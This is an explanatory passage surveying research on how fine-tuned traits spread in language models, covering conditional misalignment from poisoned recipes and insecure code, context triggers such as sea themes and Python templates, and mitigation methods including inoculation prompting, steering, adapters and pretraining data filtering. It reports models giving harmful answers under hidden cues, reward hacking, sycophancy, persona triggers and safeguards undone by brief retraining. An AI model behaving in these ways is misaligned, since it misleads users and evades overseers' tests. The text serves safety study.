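*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest test of the car example in language models. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, OpenAI models from 2024 and 2025, on recipes that were poisonous if and only if the dish contained fish or seafood. One recipe for baked cod, for example, included a tablespoon of crushed oleander leaves. The poisonous recipes made up 10%, 20% or 30% of the training data, and the rest were ordinary recipes for other dishes. If the models had learned exactly this boundary, they would have given harmful answers only when asked for a fish or seafood recipe.

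The researchers then asked eight questions that had nothing to do with recipes, such as how to make a quick buck, along with a version of each that mentioned fish or the sea. They collected 100 answers to each and looked for the broad harmful behavior known from emergent misalignment. For three of the questions, they report these rates for GPT-4o trained with 20% poisonous recipes:

| Question | Generic version | Sea-themed version |
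|---|---|---|
| Making a quick buck (in the maritime industry) | 0% | 4.3% |
| Guests from history for a (seafood) dinner party | 0% | 1.4% |
| Being bored on a road trip (fishing trip) | 0% | 8.7% |

The boundary was therefore wider than fish recipes, something like "anything to do with the sea". The training data contained recipes with and without fish but no conversations about fishing trips, which play the same role here as the red trucks. The data therefore left open whether the harmful behavior belonged to fish recipes or to the sea in general. The behavior also changed, from poisonous ingredients to harmful answers about other things. Dubiński and colleagues call this conditional misalignment, meaning harmful behavior that appears only when a prompt resembles the harmful part of the training data.

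The harmless recipes confined the misalignment to some extent, but less than the three questions suggest. The paper's main text gives a rate of zero for generic questions at every share of poisonous recipes. However, the full results in its appendix include some misaligned answers to generic questions, mostly from GPT-4.1, which gave them even with 10% poisonous recipes. In both models, the sea-themed versions had higher average rates than the generic ones at every share.

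In another experiment, the researchers mixed the insecure code from the original emergent-misalignment study with ordinary helpful conversations. With up to 90% insecure code in the mixture, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to the eight standard questions less than 0.4% of the time, and GPT-4.1 less than 2.1%. The researchers then asked the same questions but told the models to answer inside a Python template, which resembles the format of the coding tasks. With 20% insecure code in training, the rates of misaligned answers were 22.3% for GPT-4o and 31.2% for GPT-4.1. With 90%, they were 25.0% and 43.3%.

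Diluting the bad data thus had a much larger effect on ordinary prompts than on prompts that looked like code. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning both shifts a model's general tendencies and teaches it tendencies tied to a context. Harmless conversations counteract the general shift. But they contain no coding templates, so they don't contradict the rule "be harmful when the prompt looks like code", just as clips of blue cars don't contradict a rule about red ones. A larger share of insecure code didn't always increase misalignment, which on some questions was highest at an intermediate share. This pattern held when the researchers trained six copies of the model at each of three shares.

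Training on harmless conversations after the insecure code worked considerably better than mixing the two. After 10,000 such conversations, GPT-4o's rate of misaligned answers was close to zero on the standard questions and 0.41% with the coding template, compared with zero for the model without any fine-tuning. The remaining misalignment was concentrated in two of the eight questions. A rate of 0.41% may be acceptable for rude answers but not for serious harm.

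Dubiński and colleagues also reexamined the models trained to write insecure code for a security course, which had seemed not to develop emergent misalignment. GPT-4.1 still did well on the standard questions. But when a question included a note that the user was preparing class materials for legitimate purposes, 7.1% of its answers were misaligned. GPT-4.1 models trained on secure code stayed near zero with the same note, so the note alone did not cause the misalignment. In GPT-4o, the effect was only 0.3%.

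These were small experiments with deliberately harmful data, and the rates varied widely between models and questions.

### How to test a boundary

A developer has to vary the features separately to find where a boundary is. If every test compares a blue car by day with a red car by night, a model that responds only to darkness will pass. The tests should start from a blue car in daylight and change only the color, then only the type of vehicle, then only the light.

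Changing one feature at a time misses failures that occur only when two features change together, such as failing on a red car at night. With five features that each take four values, there are 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations. Testing a standard scene and every scene that differs from it in one feature takes 16 tests. Adding every scene that differs in two features brings the total to 106, which is still manageable, though each test needs repeating if the model's answers vary.

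The number of repetitions limits what a clean result can establish. If a model gives no misaligned answer in n independent tries, the true rate p could still, at the usual 95% confidence level, be as high as the solution of

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05,

which is about 3/n. For 800 answers, such as 100 answers to each of eight questions, this is roughly 0.4%.

Even this limit applies only to prompts like those in the test. Suppose one prompt in a thousand resembles a coding template, and the model gives a misaligned answer to 22.3% of those and to no others. Its overall rate is then about 0.02%. A test with 800 prompts drawn at random from real use would have about an 84% chance of finding no misaligned answers, yet a service that handled a million prompts a day would produce about 220 of them. If the developer instead used a fixed list of questions without any code, the test would find none, however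 often it was repeated.

This is why the tests have to include cues from the training context. A developer can note the topics, formats and standard phrases in each training dataset and add them to the ordinary test questions, as Dubiński and colleagues did with the sea and the Python template. Tests should also cover the kind of work the model does, not just conversation. Dubiński and colleagues cite earlier work by MacDiarmid and colleagues on models that had learned to reward hack. Safety training on chat-like prompts eliminated these models' misalignment in chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained when they carried out tasks as agents.

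Some cues are hard to guess even from the training data. In one experiment, GPT-4.1 learned to answer as Hitler when a question asked for a particular answer format. To prevent this, the researchers added the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" during training. This is an example of inoculation prompting, which the next section explains. When tested without any such instruction, most copies of the model rarely or never claimed to be Hitler. With the original instruction, they almost always did. Many also did so when told "Never adopt any unexpected characters", which means the opposite but shares most of the words, though the rate varied greatly between copies.

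Automated search can help find such cues. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) introduces a tool called SURF, which starts from a description of a failure, such as contradicting a user for no reason. It tries prompts with different combinations of attributes and concentrates on those that produce the failure most reliably. The paper reports that behavior applied in the wrong context is widespread in leading commercial models. An outside evaluator with no access to a model's weights or training data could use a tool like this, but would still have to know which failure to describe. Dubiński and colleagues think that searching all possible triggers may be impractical, and that it is unclear whether a broader set of standard tests would reliably catch the unknown ones.

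## Changing the training process so that one trait spreads and another does not

Contrast examples work only if the developer has examples that show the wanted behavior without the unwanted one, and these can be scarce. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues, 2026) mentions code samples that are well documented but contain a security vulnerability. If most of a dataset looks like this, a developer who deletes the flawed samples also deletes most of the examples of good documentation. Similarly, a manufacturer that wants its model to learn skilled driving but not speeding might have a million clips of excellent drivers, but hardly any in which they keep to the speed limit.

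Researchers call it selective generalization when a model learns a desired trait and applies it widely, without learning an undesired trait that appears in the same data. If every example shows both traits, the examples don't favor learning one without the other, so the developer has to separate them some other way. Since 2025, researchers have tried to do this by changing the training process.

It is easy to make such a method look good, since a model that learns nothing doesn't pick up the bad trait either. Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, therefore measure both traits on new inputs. Let D be how often a model shows the desired trait and U how often it shows the undesired one. They compare each method with the model before fine-tuning, a model trained in the ordinary way on the mixed data, and a model trained on clean data that show only the desired trait. The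 score is

(D − D_before) / (D_clean − D_before) − (U − U_before) / (U_mixed − U_before),

with each fraction limited to between 0 and 1. A model that learned nothing scores 0, and so does one that fully learned both traits. Suppose clean data would raise smooth braking from 20% to 100% of trips, and ordinary training on the mixed data raises speeding from 0% to 80%. A method that ends with 80% smooth braking and 20% speeding scores 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5.

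### Asking for the unwanted trait

The simplest method is inoculation prompting. The developer adds an instruction that asks for the unwanted trait to the start of every training example, leaves the questions and answers unchanged, and removes the instruction after training. With the speeding drivers, every clip would carry the label "ignore the speed limit", and the model would then drive for customers without that label.

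*Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) showed, using two harmless traits, that a change to the training prompts can let one trait spread while largely preventing the other from spreading. The researchers rewrote the answers to short math problems in Spanish and in capital letters. After ordinary fine-tuning on these answers, GPT-4.1 also answered unrelated requests in Spanish and capitals. When every training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the fine-tuned model answered unrelated requests in English almost every time, but still often in capitals. When the examples instead began with an instruction to capitalize, the model answered in Spanish with almost no capitals.

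The method also works when the two traits occur in separate examples. In another dataset, half the answers were in Spanish and half in French. A model trained on it answered unrelated requests in Spanish about 60% of the time and in French about 40%. When the researchers put the Spanish instruction before only the Spanish examples, the model reliably answered in French. Putting the French instruction before only the French examples made it answer in Spanish.

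Tan and colleagues then used a single instruction, "You are a malicious, evil assistant", against emergent misalignment. They tried it on three datasets that normally cause broad misalignment. One contained insecure code, another reward hacking, and the third harmless but odd tastes in art and music, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. The instruction greatly reduced broad misalignment in all three cases. The models still learned the narrow behavior, such as writing insecure code, perhaps because the instruction described only the broad trait.

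Riché and colleagues report that MacDiarmid and colleagues tested the method in production reinforcement learning, where it reduced the emergent misalignment that follows from reward hacking by 75–90%. The models still learned to reward hack, as they did in Jose and Stastny's smaller experiment.

In reinforcement learning, unlike ordinary fine-tuning, the model produces its own training examples, so it may try cheating more often if its instructions say that cheating is fine. To avoid this, Azarbal and colleagues proposed having the model produce its answers under an instruction that discourages cheating, then training it on the same answers under an instruction that encourages cheating. Riché and colleagues also describe this method.

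### Why a request can prevent learning

Tan and colleagues think the instruction works by making the trait less surprising. Let z be the model's internal score for answering in Spanish, and let p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) be the resulting probability of a Spanish answer. If the training answer is in Spanish, the usual penalty is −ln p, and its derivative with respect to z is

−(1 − p).

The size of this derivative determines how hard training pushes the model toward Spanish. To use invented percentages, suppose that without an instruction the model would answer an English math problem in Spanish 1% of the time. The size of the derivative is then 0.99. If the instruction raises the probability to 95%, the size falls to 0.05. The instruction doesn't make capitals more likely, so the corresponding value for capitals stays near 0.99, and most of the change in the weights goes into producing capitals.

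Several of the paper's experiments support this explanation. An instruction reduced emergent misalignment from insecure code only if it described the behavior. An instruction saying that the model's code often contains subtle errors worked, but a similar one saying only that users often ask for code did not, and neither did a meaningless string of characters.

In another experiment, the researchers first taught Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, that a character called Bob speaks Spanish and another called Alice writes in capitals. They then fine-tuned it on capitalized Spanish answers. The instruction "You are Bob." reduced the learning of Spanish about as well as an explicit request for Spanish. "You are Alice." reduced the learning of capitals much less than an explicit request for capitals did, so a learned association can't always replace an explicit request.

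Tan and colleagues use the same idea to explain why insecure code did much less damage when it was presented as part of a security course. That framing gave the model a reason for the flaws, which made the code less surprising and acted as an unintended inoculation.

Inoculation also creates a new case of underspecification. If the instruction to speak Spanish accompanies every training example, then "always use capitals" and "use capitals when told to speak Spanish" both fit the data, just as "drive" and "drive if the hood is blue" both fit clips from a blue fleet. Riché and Warncke argue that a fixed training instruction can make any trait depend on it, including the wanted one. This might be why the Spanish instruction also weakened GPT-4.1's learning of capitals. Tan and colleagues could not explain this effect, which did not occur in Qwen2.5-7B.

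The method is meant to create this dependence for the unwanted trait, but the developer doesn't control exactly which prompts bring the trait back. Tan and colleagues found inoculated traits relatively easy to elicit. A short prompt about writing code, with no mention of malice, made the inoculated insecure-code models broadly misaligned. The model described in the previous section, which claimed to be Hitler when told never to adopt unexpected characters, had the same problem.

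### Adding a few clean examples

Dymkiewicz and colleagues try to narrow this dependence with a small number of contrast examples. In their version of inoculation, most training examples show both traits and carry the usual instruction, but 5% are clean, showing the wanted trait without the unwanted one. The clean examples have varied prompts that don't call for the unwanted trait, including neutral prompts, unrelated statements and explicit instructions against it. The researchers repeat the clean examples until they make up 25% of the examples used in training. Unlike ordinary inoculation, this method includes training examples that show the wanted trait without the inoculation instruction.

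They tested this with six combinations of models and traits. In one, the wanted trait was answering in French and the unwanted one was writing in capitals. In another, a Llama model with 70 billion weights was trained on medical advice that was dangerous but presented decisions in a useful way. In all six combinations, models trained with the new version showed less of the unwanted trait than models trained with ordinary inoculation, and on average they kept more of the wanted one. They also showed less emergent misalignment in all three combinations that involved harmful advice. Repetition explains only part of the gain, because ordinary inoculation with the same repeated examples improved less.

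The clean examples have to show the wanted trait. When the researchers replaced them with ordinary answers that were neither French nor capitalized, the model answered in French barely more often than before fine-tuning. Leakage rises substantially if an example with the unwanted trait gets into the clean set, but hardly changes if a clean example gets the inoculation instruction. A developer with an unreliable filter should therefore treat an example as clean only when they are confident that it is, even if few remain. Repetition reduced leakage even when only 1% of the data was clean.

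A model trained this way still shows the unwanted trait if prompted to. To limit which prompts work, the researchers added a password. The mixed examples asked for the unwanted trait only when the password was present, while some clean examples contained a wrong password. Even the most effective wrong or altered password then elicited much less of the trait than the correct one. A company could delete the password from users' messages before they reach the model. However, the researchers did not run an automated search for other prompts that elicit the trait. They also knew which examples were clean because they had written both a clean and a mixed answer to every request. A developer with real data would not have these pairs.

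### Adding the trait inside the network

A developer can also supply the unwanted trait through the network's internal activity instead of its prompt. At each layer, a language model represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers, h. To find the numbers that go with a trait, researchers collect responses that show it and responses that don't, average the activity over each group, and subtract one average from the other. The result is a vector v. In preventative steering, the program adds a multiple of this vector at one layer throughout fine-tuning,

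h ← h + α · v,

and stops adding it when training ends. The strength α is a setting that the developer chooses. The reasoning is the same as for inoculation prompting. The vector already makes the model show the trait, so the weights have less need to change in order to produce it.

In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works and what else it changes. They fine-tuned three models, with 7 to 14 billion weights, on data that encouraged either sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) or hallucination (making things up). Without steering, the models showed the trait at rates of 89% to 100%. With the strongest steering, sycophancy fell to between 28% and 76%, depending on the model, but hallucination fell only to between 70% and 95%.

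Steering against hallucination had a larger effect on compliance with harmful requests, which the researchers had not targeted. On HarmBench, a collection of such requests, the compliance rate fell from 61.0% with no steering to 22.0% at the strongest setting in Llama-3.1-8B, from 72.3% to 4.4% in Qwen2.5-7B, and from 91.2% to 6.3% in Qwen2.5-14B. This may be partly because the hallucination data weakened the models' refusals and steering prevented some of that damage. Steering against sycophancy had smaller and less consistent effects. In the Llama model, compliance on HarmBench rose from 8.2% to 11.9%, while compliance with unsafe requests on another test fell slightly.

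Most of these side effects made the models safer, but a developer could easily have missed them, because scores on a general knowledge test changed by at most 2.1 percentage points within any series of settings and the answers remained coherent. Each result comes from a single training run, and Tang and colleagues give no confidence intervals, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

Another approach doesn't represent the unwanted trait at all. It penalizes the model for changing its behavior on unrelated requests. The training objective is

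L = L_task + λ · KL(π_new ‖ π_old),

where L_task is the ordinary penalty on the training examples, and π_new and π_old are the probabilities that the fine-tuned and original models give to possible outputs. The KL term (short for Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far apart they are:

KL(π_new ‖ π_old) = Σ π_new(y) · ln [π_new(y) / π_old(y)],

where the sum is over the outputs y. The program computes this term on data that show neither trait, and λ sets how much it counts.

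Suppose the original model answers an unrelated question in Spanish 1% of the time and the fine-tuned model does so 50% of the time. If we consider only the choice of language, the penalty is 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.01) + 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.99), or about 1.6. The same increase in the use of capitals would also add a penalty of about 1.6, because the formula doesn't distinguish changes the developer wanted from changes they didn't. That suits a developer who wants no changes outside the training task, but selective generalization requires one of the traits to spread. In Riché and colleagues' comparison, the KL penalty did worst overall, even though they tried three values of λ and kept the best one for each test.

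They also tested concept ablation fine-tuning. During training, this method removes the internal directions that represent the unwanted concept, so the model can't use them. On average, it also did worse than the best methods.

### Inoculation adapters

Riché and colleagues' own method replaces the prompt or vector with an adapter. If W is one of the model's weight matrices, an adapter adds the product of two much smaller matrices, B · A. The method has three steps:

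1. Train an inoculation adapter, B₁A₁, on data that show only the unwanted trait.
2. Attach this adapter and freeze it, then train a second adapter, B₂A₂, on the data that show both traits. The model calculates with W + B₁A₁ + B₂A₂, but only B₂ and A₂ can change.
3. Discard the inoculation adapter and use W + B₂A₂.

In the example of the speeding drivers, the first adapter would learn to speed from another source, and the second would train on the million clips with the first attached. Since the first adapter already accounts for the speeding, the second should mainly learn steering and braking.

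The researchers tested the method in nine setups, each a combination of a model and two traits. The models had between 7 and 70 billion weights. The unwanted traits included sycophancy, hate speech, poetic style and the emergent misalignment caused by training on bad medical, financial or extreme-sports advice. In one setup, the training data were dangerous extreme-sports tips in French, and the model was supposed to learn to answer in French without becoming misaligned. The inoculation adapter had learned misalignment from ordinary conversations that another model had rewritten to be egregiously harmful. After the researchers removed this adapter, the model answered in French about as much as one trained with inoculation prompting, but was less misaligned.

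In this example, the inoculation adapter's data had nothing to do with sports, so a developer could collect data on an unwanted trait once and reuse it for many tasks. In the six setups where the researchers compared the two, an adapter trained on data that matched the task did not suppress the trait significantly better than one trained on data that didn't. An adapter with random weights had almost no effect, though, and one trained on an unrelated trait was much less effective than one trained on the unwanted trait.

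#### French without the cipher

An adapter can also suppress skills that the model does not have yet. Inoculation prompting can't do this reliably, because asking for a skill that the model lacks doesn't make the skill appear. To test this, Riché and colleagues trained a 70-billion-weight Llama model on French answers written in a cipher. The cipher moves the letter at position i of each word, counting from zero, forward in the alphabet by

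(7 + i) mod 21

places. In the French word "chat", the letters move by 7, 8, 9 and 10 places, which gives "jpjd". The wanted trait was answering in French, with or without the cipher, and the unwanted one was the ability to write coherent answers in the cipher. The model never saw an ordinary French word during this training.

With ordinary fine-tuning, the model began to learn the cipher. On a scale from 0 to 1, the quality of its decoded French was close to 0 with 5,000 examples, about 0.05 with 15,000 and above 0.20 with 50,000. Inoculation prompting did not prevent the model from learning the cipher. With an inoculation adapter that had already learned the cipher from other text, the model learned to answer in French without reliably learning the cipher.

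This result is unusual because it concerns ability and not just willingness. But the ordinary model was still poor at the cipher after 50,000 examples, so the adapter prevented only the beginnings of a skill. Llama models also know some French before any fine-tuning, so this one probably acquired more of a habit of using French than a knowledge of it. And a person can know a cipher without knowing the language written in it, or the reverse, whereas anyone who can drive a blue car can drive a red one.

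#### The trade-off between the two traits

On average, the plain inoculation adapter suppressed the unwanted trait strongly but kept less of the wanted one than inoculation prompting or preventative steering. The researchers therefore tried two variants with gates, which are small trained components that scale an adapter's contribution up or down depending on the text. In the first, a gate weakens the frozen inoculation adapter where the training data don't require it. This variant kept about as much of the wanted trait as preventative steering and suppressed the unwanted one more strongly. In the second, separate gates also control the task adapter, so that it contributes more where the inoculation adapter contributes less. This variant kept about as much of the wanted trait as ordinary fine-tuning, but suppressed the unwanted one only about as strongly as preventative steering did.

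No variant was best at everything, and the results differed greatly between setups. The averages over the nine setups have such wide confidence intervals that the size of the advantage over the best older methods is unclear. The comparison favored the older methods in one respect, because in the four setups with emergent misalignment, the researchers tried three versions each of inoculation prompting and preventative steering and kept the best of each, but used the first inoculation adapter they trained.

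#### Leftover triggers

The clearest advantage of inoculation adapters is that they leave fewer accidental triggers. The researchers chose three setups in which inoculation prompting creates such triggers, then tested each model with prompts that resemble the inoculation instruction but don't ask for the unwanted trait. Some had the same sentence structure as the instruction, some shared a keyword with it, some were about the same subject as the training data, and some said the opposite, such as "You do not give dangerous extreme sports advice."

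After inoculation prompting, all four kinds of prompt could bring the unwanted trait back. After training with a plain inoculation adapter, the researchers found no new triggers in these three setups, although in another setup the adapter may have slightly strengthened an existing tendency to write poetically in response to prompts about writing. The variant with one kind of gate had some weak triggers, and the variant with gates on both adapters had several clear ones. Variants that retained the wanted trait better therefore also had more triggers.

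Removing the adapter is the likely reason for the difference. A model trained with an inoculation prompt can come to depend on the prompt's wording, and users can later type similar words. A model may also come to depend on an inoculation adapter, but users can't put the adapter back by typing. The researchers also had another AI model search for harmful triggers in 20 conversations with each model. The prompts it found did not make the plain-adapter models significantly more misaligned than the original model. The researchers call this weak evidence that such triggers are absent or much rarer.

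Direct requests for the unwanted trait still worked after every kind of inoculation. They even worked, to a lesser extent, on models trained only on clean data, so Riché and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning itself weakens a model's refusals.

### Training only some of the layers

The methods so far give the model a substitute for the unwanted trait or penalize change. A developer could also restrict learning to certain parts of the network. The evidence for this comes from *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, the study that found a regular relationship between how often a persona appears on familiar topics and how often it appears on unfamiliar ones.

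The researchers fine-tuned five models on answers that showed one of two personas. The unsafe persona gave dangerous advice about medicine or extreme sports, and the sycophantic one agreed with users' mistaken beliefs about law or medicine. The other topics included cooking, home repairs and finance. In most cases, the rates fell close to the line introduced earlier,

Φ⁻¹(p_out) ≈ a + b · Φ⁻¹(p_in),

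where p_in is the rate on the training topic, p_out is the rate on another topic, and Φ⁻¹ is the probit transform. The intercept a and slope b depend on the pair of topics, but they were roughly the same for different models when the whole network could change. From medical advice to advice on home repairs, the line accounted for 97% of the variation in the transformed rates.

Changing the usual training settings, such as the learning rate, the length of training or the weight decay (a penalty on large weights), mostly moved a model along this line and had little effect on the line itself. A developer who trained more gently would see less unsafe advice about home repairs, but only because the model had also learned less of the medical behavior. If the medical behavior stands for something the developer wants, these settings can't keep it in its domain without weakening it.

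Training only three consecutive layers and freezing the rest did change the slope. From medical advice to home repairs, the slope was 0.63 when the researchers trained the bottom three layers, which process the text first, and 0.37 when they trained the top three. In all ten pairs of topics they tested, the slope for unsafe advice was lower when they trained the top three.

Turning these slopes into rates also requires the intercepts. Suppose, for illustration, that the intercept a is −0.5 in both cases. If the model gives unsafe medical advice 97.7% of the time, its position on the bell curve is 2. With the bottom layers, its position for home repairs is −0.5 + 0.63 · 2 = 0.76, or a rate of about 78%. With the top layers, it is −0.5 + 0.37 · 2 = 0.24, or about 59%.

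| Rate on medical questions | Home repairs, bottom three layers | Home repairs, top three layers |
|---|---|---|
| 16% | 13% | 19% |
| 50% | 31% | 31% |
| 84% | 55% | 45% |
| 97.7% | 78% | 59% |

A developer could reach the same 59% by training the bottom layers less, but the medical rate would fall from 97.7% to about 88%. The table also shows that a lower slope helps only when the model has learned the behavior well. With these assumed intercepts, training the top layers makes the spread slightly worse at low rates.

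The measured rates show a similar pattern. The researchers paired bottom-layer and top-layer models that had learned the unsafe persona about equally well on the training topic. Across 1,450 comparisons on other topics, the top-layer model was less unsafe 63.2% of the time, but the median difference was only about 2 percentage points. When both models showed the persona at least half the time on the training topic, those figures rose to 94.4% and 28 points.

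Sycophancy was about as common on other topics as on the training topic, whichever layers the researchers trained. The paper suggests that sycophancy spreads more easily than unsafe advice, so that the model treats every topic as if it were the training topic. Nobody knows why the choice of layers matters for the unsafe persona but not the sycophantic one. The researchers could most easily produce unsafe answers by adding a vector to the middle layers, which doesn't explain why training the top layers limits the spread of unsafe advice.

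Training the top layers can also limit the spread of useful skills. When the researchers trained a model to answer questions about Wikipedia passages, improvements from later layers carried over less to other kinds of text and to other languages. The method is therefore better suited to a rule that should apply only to certain inputs than to a skill like the speeding drivers', which should work on every road. A developer might train the red-car rule into the top layers, hoping that less of the refusal spreads to blue cars, but would need to check whether refusal spreads like unsafe advice or like sycophancy.

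The line can give such a developer a rough early estimate. When the researchers predicted the rates for a model they had left out of the calculation, the typical error was about 10 percentage points for both personas. In 7 of 50 tests with the unsafe persona, the predictions were worse than using that model's average. The rates also depend on the definition of "unsafe". In a large sample of medical and home-repair answers, 25.4% were unsafe by the study's own standard, compared with 4.3% by the standard from the original emergent-misalignment work. The slope was lower for the top layers under both standards.

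### What each method requires and leaves behind

Researchers have not tested all of these methods on the same data, so the table gives only a rough comparison.

| Method | What the developer needs beforehand | What it suppresses | Wanted behavior it can lose | What it leaves behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inoculation prompting | An instruction that makes the model show the unwanted trait | Traits the model can already show on request | Some of the wanted trait, such as capitals in GPT-4.1 | Triggers that resemble the instruction, or even negate it |
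| Inoculation prompting with clean examples | The same instruction and a small set of reliably clean examples | The same traits, across a wider range of prompts | Less than ordinary inoculation, on average | The trait when a prompt asks for it |
| Preventative steering | Responses with and without the trait, to calculate a vector | Part of the trait | Some of the wanted trait, with possible changes in refusals | Often much of the trait, as in Tang and colleagues' tests |
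| KL penalty | Unrelated data, but no knowledge of the trait | Any change on unrelated requests | The spread of the wanted trait | Both traits on inputs like the training data |
| Plain inoculation adapter | Data that show only the unwanted trait | Existing traits and some new skills | More than inoculation prompting or steering | The trait when a prompt asks for it, but few accidental triggers |
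| Training only the top layers | No knowledge of the trait, but tests on other topics to measure the slope | The spread of unsafe advice, but not of sycophancy | The spread of useful skills | The trait on the training topic |

Inoculation and steering can separate two traits because the developer specifies which one is unwanted. The developer must therefore have noticed the unwanted trait first. The researchers in these experiments chose that trait themselves, but Ye and colleagues found that people are poor at predicting side effects from the training data. The KL penalty and the restriction to top layers don't require the developer to identify the unwanted trait, but because they don't use this information, they can't exempt the trait that the developer wants to spread.

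## Removing the ability instead of forbidding its use

Except for the experiment with French written in cipher, the methods in the last two sections change what a model is inclined to do, whereas Yudkowsky's sentence about the cars is about what it can do. To check his claim for a real system, a developer has to find out whether the model lacks an ability or has it but doesn't use it.

### A test of absence

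Researchers test for a missing ability by training the model on the forbidden task and measuring how quickly it improves. Let T(M) be the amount of such training that model M needs to reach a fixed standard, and let M₀ be a similar model that never had the ability. The measure is

T(M) / T(M₀).

A ratio close to 1 means the ability is absent, as far as the test can show, while a ratio close to 0 means the model had most of the ability all along.

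A refusal fails this test, because the new training only has to undo the color check. If a model starting from nothing needed a million clips and one that had learned to park red cars instead of driving them needed a hundred, the ratio would be 0.0001. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes an earlier finding by Jain and colleagues that fine-tuning typically adds a thin "wrapper" around an ability, and that a little more training on a relevant task revives the ability. It also reports that other researchers could consistently undo the existing safeguards for openly available models within several hundred training steps.

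A model can behave as if it lacks an ability and still retain some of it in its weights. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained a language model with 100 million weights on equal amounts of English and Korean, and another of the same design on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's output probabilities on both languages, until the difference almost vanished. Its outputs showed no knowledge of Korean, but when both models were trained on Korean text, the copy learned much faster than the English-only model. A third model, which started from random weights and was trained to copy the same outputs, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. The copy's faster learning must therefore have come from the weights it kept from its bilingual training.

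The test can only show that one way of retraining is slow, and somebody may find a faster one. The result also depends on the choice of M₀. A model trained without Korean is a fair comparison for Korean, but a model trained without red cars isn't one for driving red cars, because it can probably drive them already.

### Leaving the material out of pretraining

The most direct way to keep a model from learning something is to leave it out of the training data. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of a language model's training, when it learns to predict huge amounts of text. O'Brien and colleagues pretrained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), after removing documents on biological topics that serve as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Their stronger filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list, which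 was 8.42% of the documents in the main stage. A weaker version sent some of the flagged documents to a small classifier and kept those classified as harmless. Filtering used less than 1% as much computation as training.

The filtered models scored near chance when they judged each possible answer separately, and the researchers saw no loss on tests of unrelated knowledge and common sense. Ordinary multiple-choice questions were a less reliable measure, because always picking the longest of the four answers scored 46% on the original test. The researchers therefore discarded questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone.

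In the relearning test, the filtered models substantially resisted 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens about the removed topics, more than ten times as much as safeguards added after pretraining withstood. Ordinary training on encyclopedia articles also failed to restore the knowledge, although it quickly weakened circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a finished model's internal activity on forbidden topics. Still, 300 million tokens is only about 0.05% of what the models saw in pretraining. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that the computation costs little, but think good text would be harder to obtain. The collection they used, together with its tests, reportedly cost over $200,000 to make.

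In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to produce models that know biology but not medicine. They removed only the medical tokens from training documents, such as a sentence about infections in a document about farming. Their models had between 61 million and 1.8 billion weights. To match the largest one at predicting medical text, an unfiltered model would need about 1/7,000 as much training computation, compared with about 1/30 when they removed whole documents. The filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Token filtering slightly reduced their biology scores and had no effect on less related subjects. Both kinds of filtering became more effective as the models grew.

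Rathi and Radford also measured how much medical text each model needed to catch up with an unfiltered one. At 1.8 billion weights, the token-filtered model needed 13 times as much as a model that had learned medicine and then undergone unlearning, which is training intended to remove that knowledge. The document-filtered model needed only 1.5 times as much, a far smaller advantage than O'Brien and colleagues found with document filtering. The two teams removed different subjects and compared against different safeguards, but O'Brien and colleagues also deliberately removed too much rather than too little. How much training it takes to undo filtering seems to depend heavily on how much the filter misses.

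Rathi and Radford found that token removal made a model better at refusing, although one might expect an ignorant model to have trouble recognizing what it should refuse. After the same refusal training, the token-filtered model refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, and refused other requests no more often. They think it had learned to recognize text of a kind it had never trained on. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. Filtered models were also poor at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease, so a developer couldn't easily forbid one part of the removed field and permit another.

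Some developers of biological models already filter their training data. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), Evo 2's training data left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes (animals, plants and other organisms whose cells have a nucleus), and ESM3-open's left out a large set of viral proteins. The paper points out that nobody knows how Evo 2 would have performed without the filter, so the filter's effect is hard to judge. *DETER* (2026) explores whether developers could also use the excluded text, by periodically training the model against it during pretraining so that the subject becomes harder to learn later.

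### Confining a topic to weights that can be deleted

Filtering requires someone to find the forbidden material, and whatever they miss goes into the model. In *Gradient Routing* (2024), Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues proposed a method that tolerates some misses. Normally, every training example can adjust every weight, but with gradient routing, examples labeled as forbidden adjust only a chosen region of the network, which the developer deletes after training.

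Cloud and colleagues argue that, unlike simply throwing away the labeled examples, routing also works on unlabeled ones, through an effect they call absorption. The region learns features from the labeled examples that also help to predict similar examples without a label. Those examples then produce smaller errors, so the rest of the network learns less from them.

One test used a model with 28 million weights trained on children's stories. The goal was to remove its ability to predict stories that mention forests or trees. When only some of these stories were labeled, routing removed more of that ability than filtering did, but it also made the model worse at other stories. Another test used a model with 700 million weights and routed 20 words related to virology to one region. Deleting that region damaged the model's predictions on all text. After a short repair and retraining on two virology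 documents, the model's average error (cross-entropy loss) was higher than before the deletion by 0.182 on virology and 0.032 on general text. Retraining on two documents is a light test, so it gives little evidence of how the model would hold up against serious retraining.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a stricter version called selective gradient masking. Let θ_f be the weights reserved for the forbidden topic and θ_r all the others. Training treats three kinds of example differently:

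- Examples labeled as forbidden change only θ_f.
- Examples labeled as permitted pass through the network with θ_f set to zero, and change only θ_r.
- Unlabeled examples can change both.

At the end, the developer permanently sets θ_f to zero. The second rule trains the rest of the network to work without θ_f.

The researchers used this method to remove biology from a model with 254 million weights trained on English Wikipedia, where biology articles made up 3.7% of the text. They then measured how much biology text each model needed to match a model trained on all the text.

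| Method | Biology tokens needed to catch up |
|---|---|
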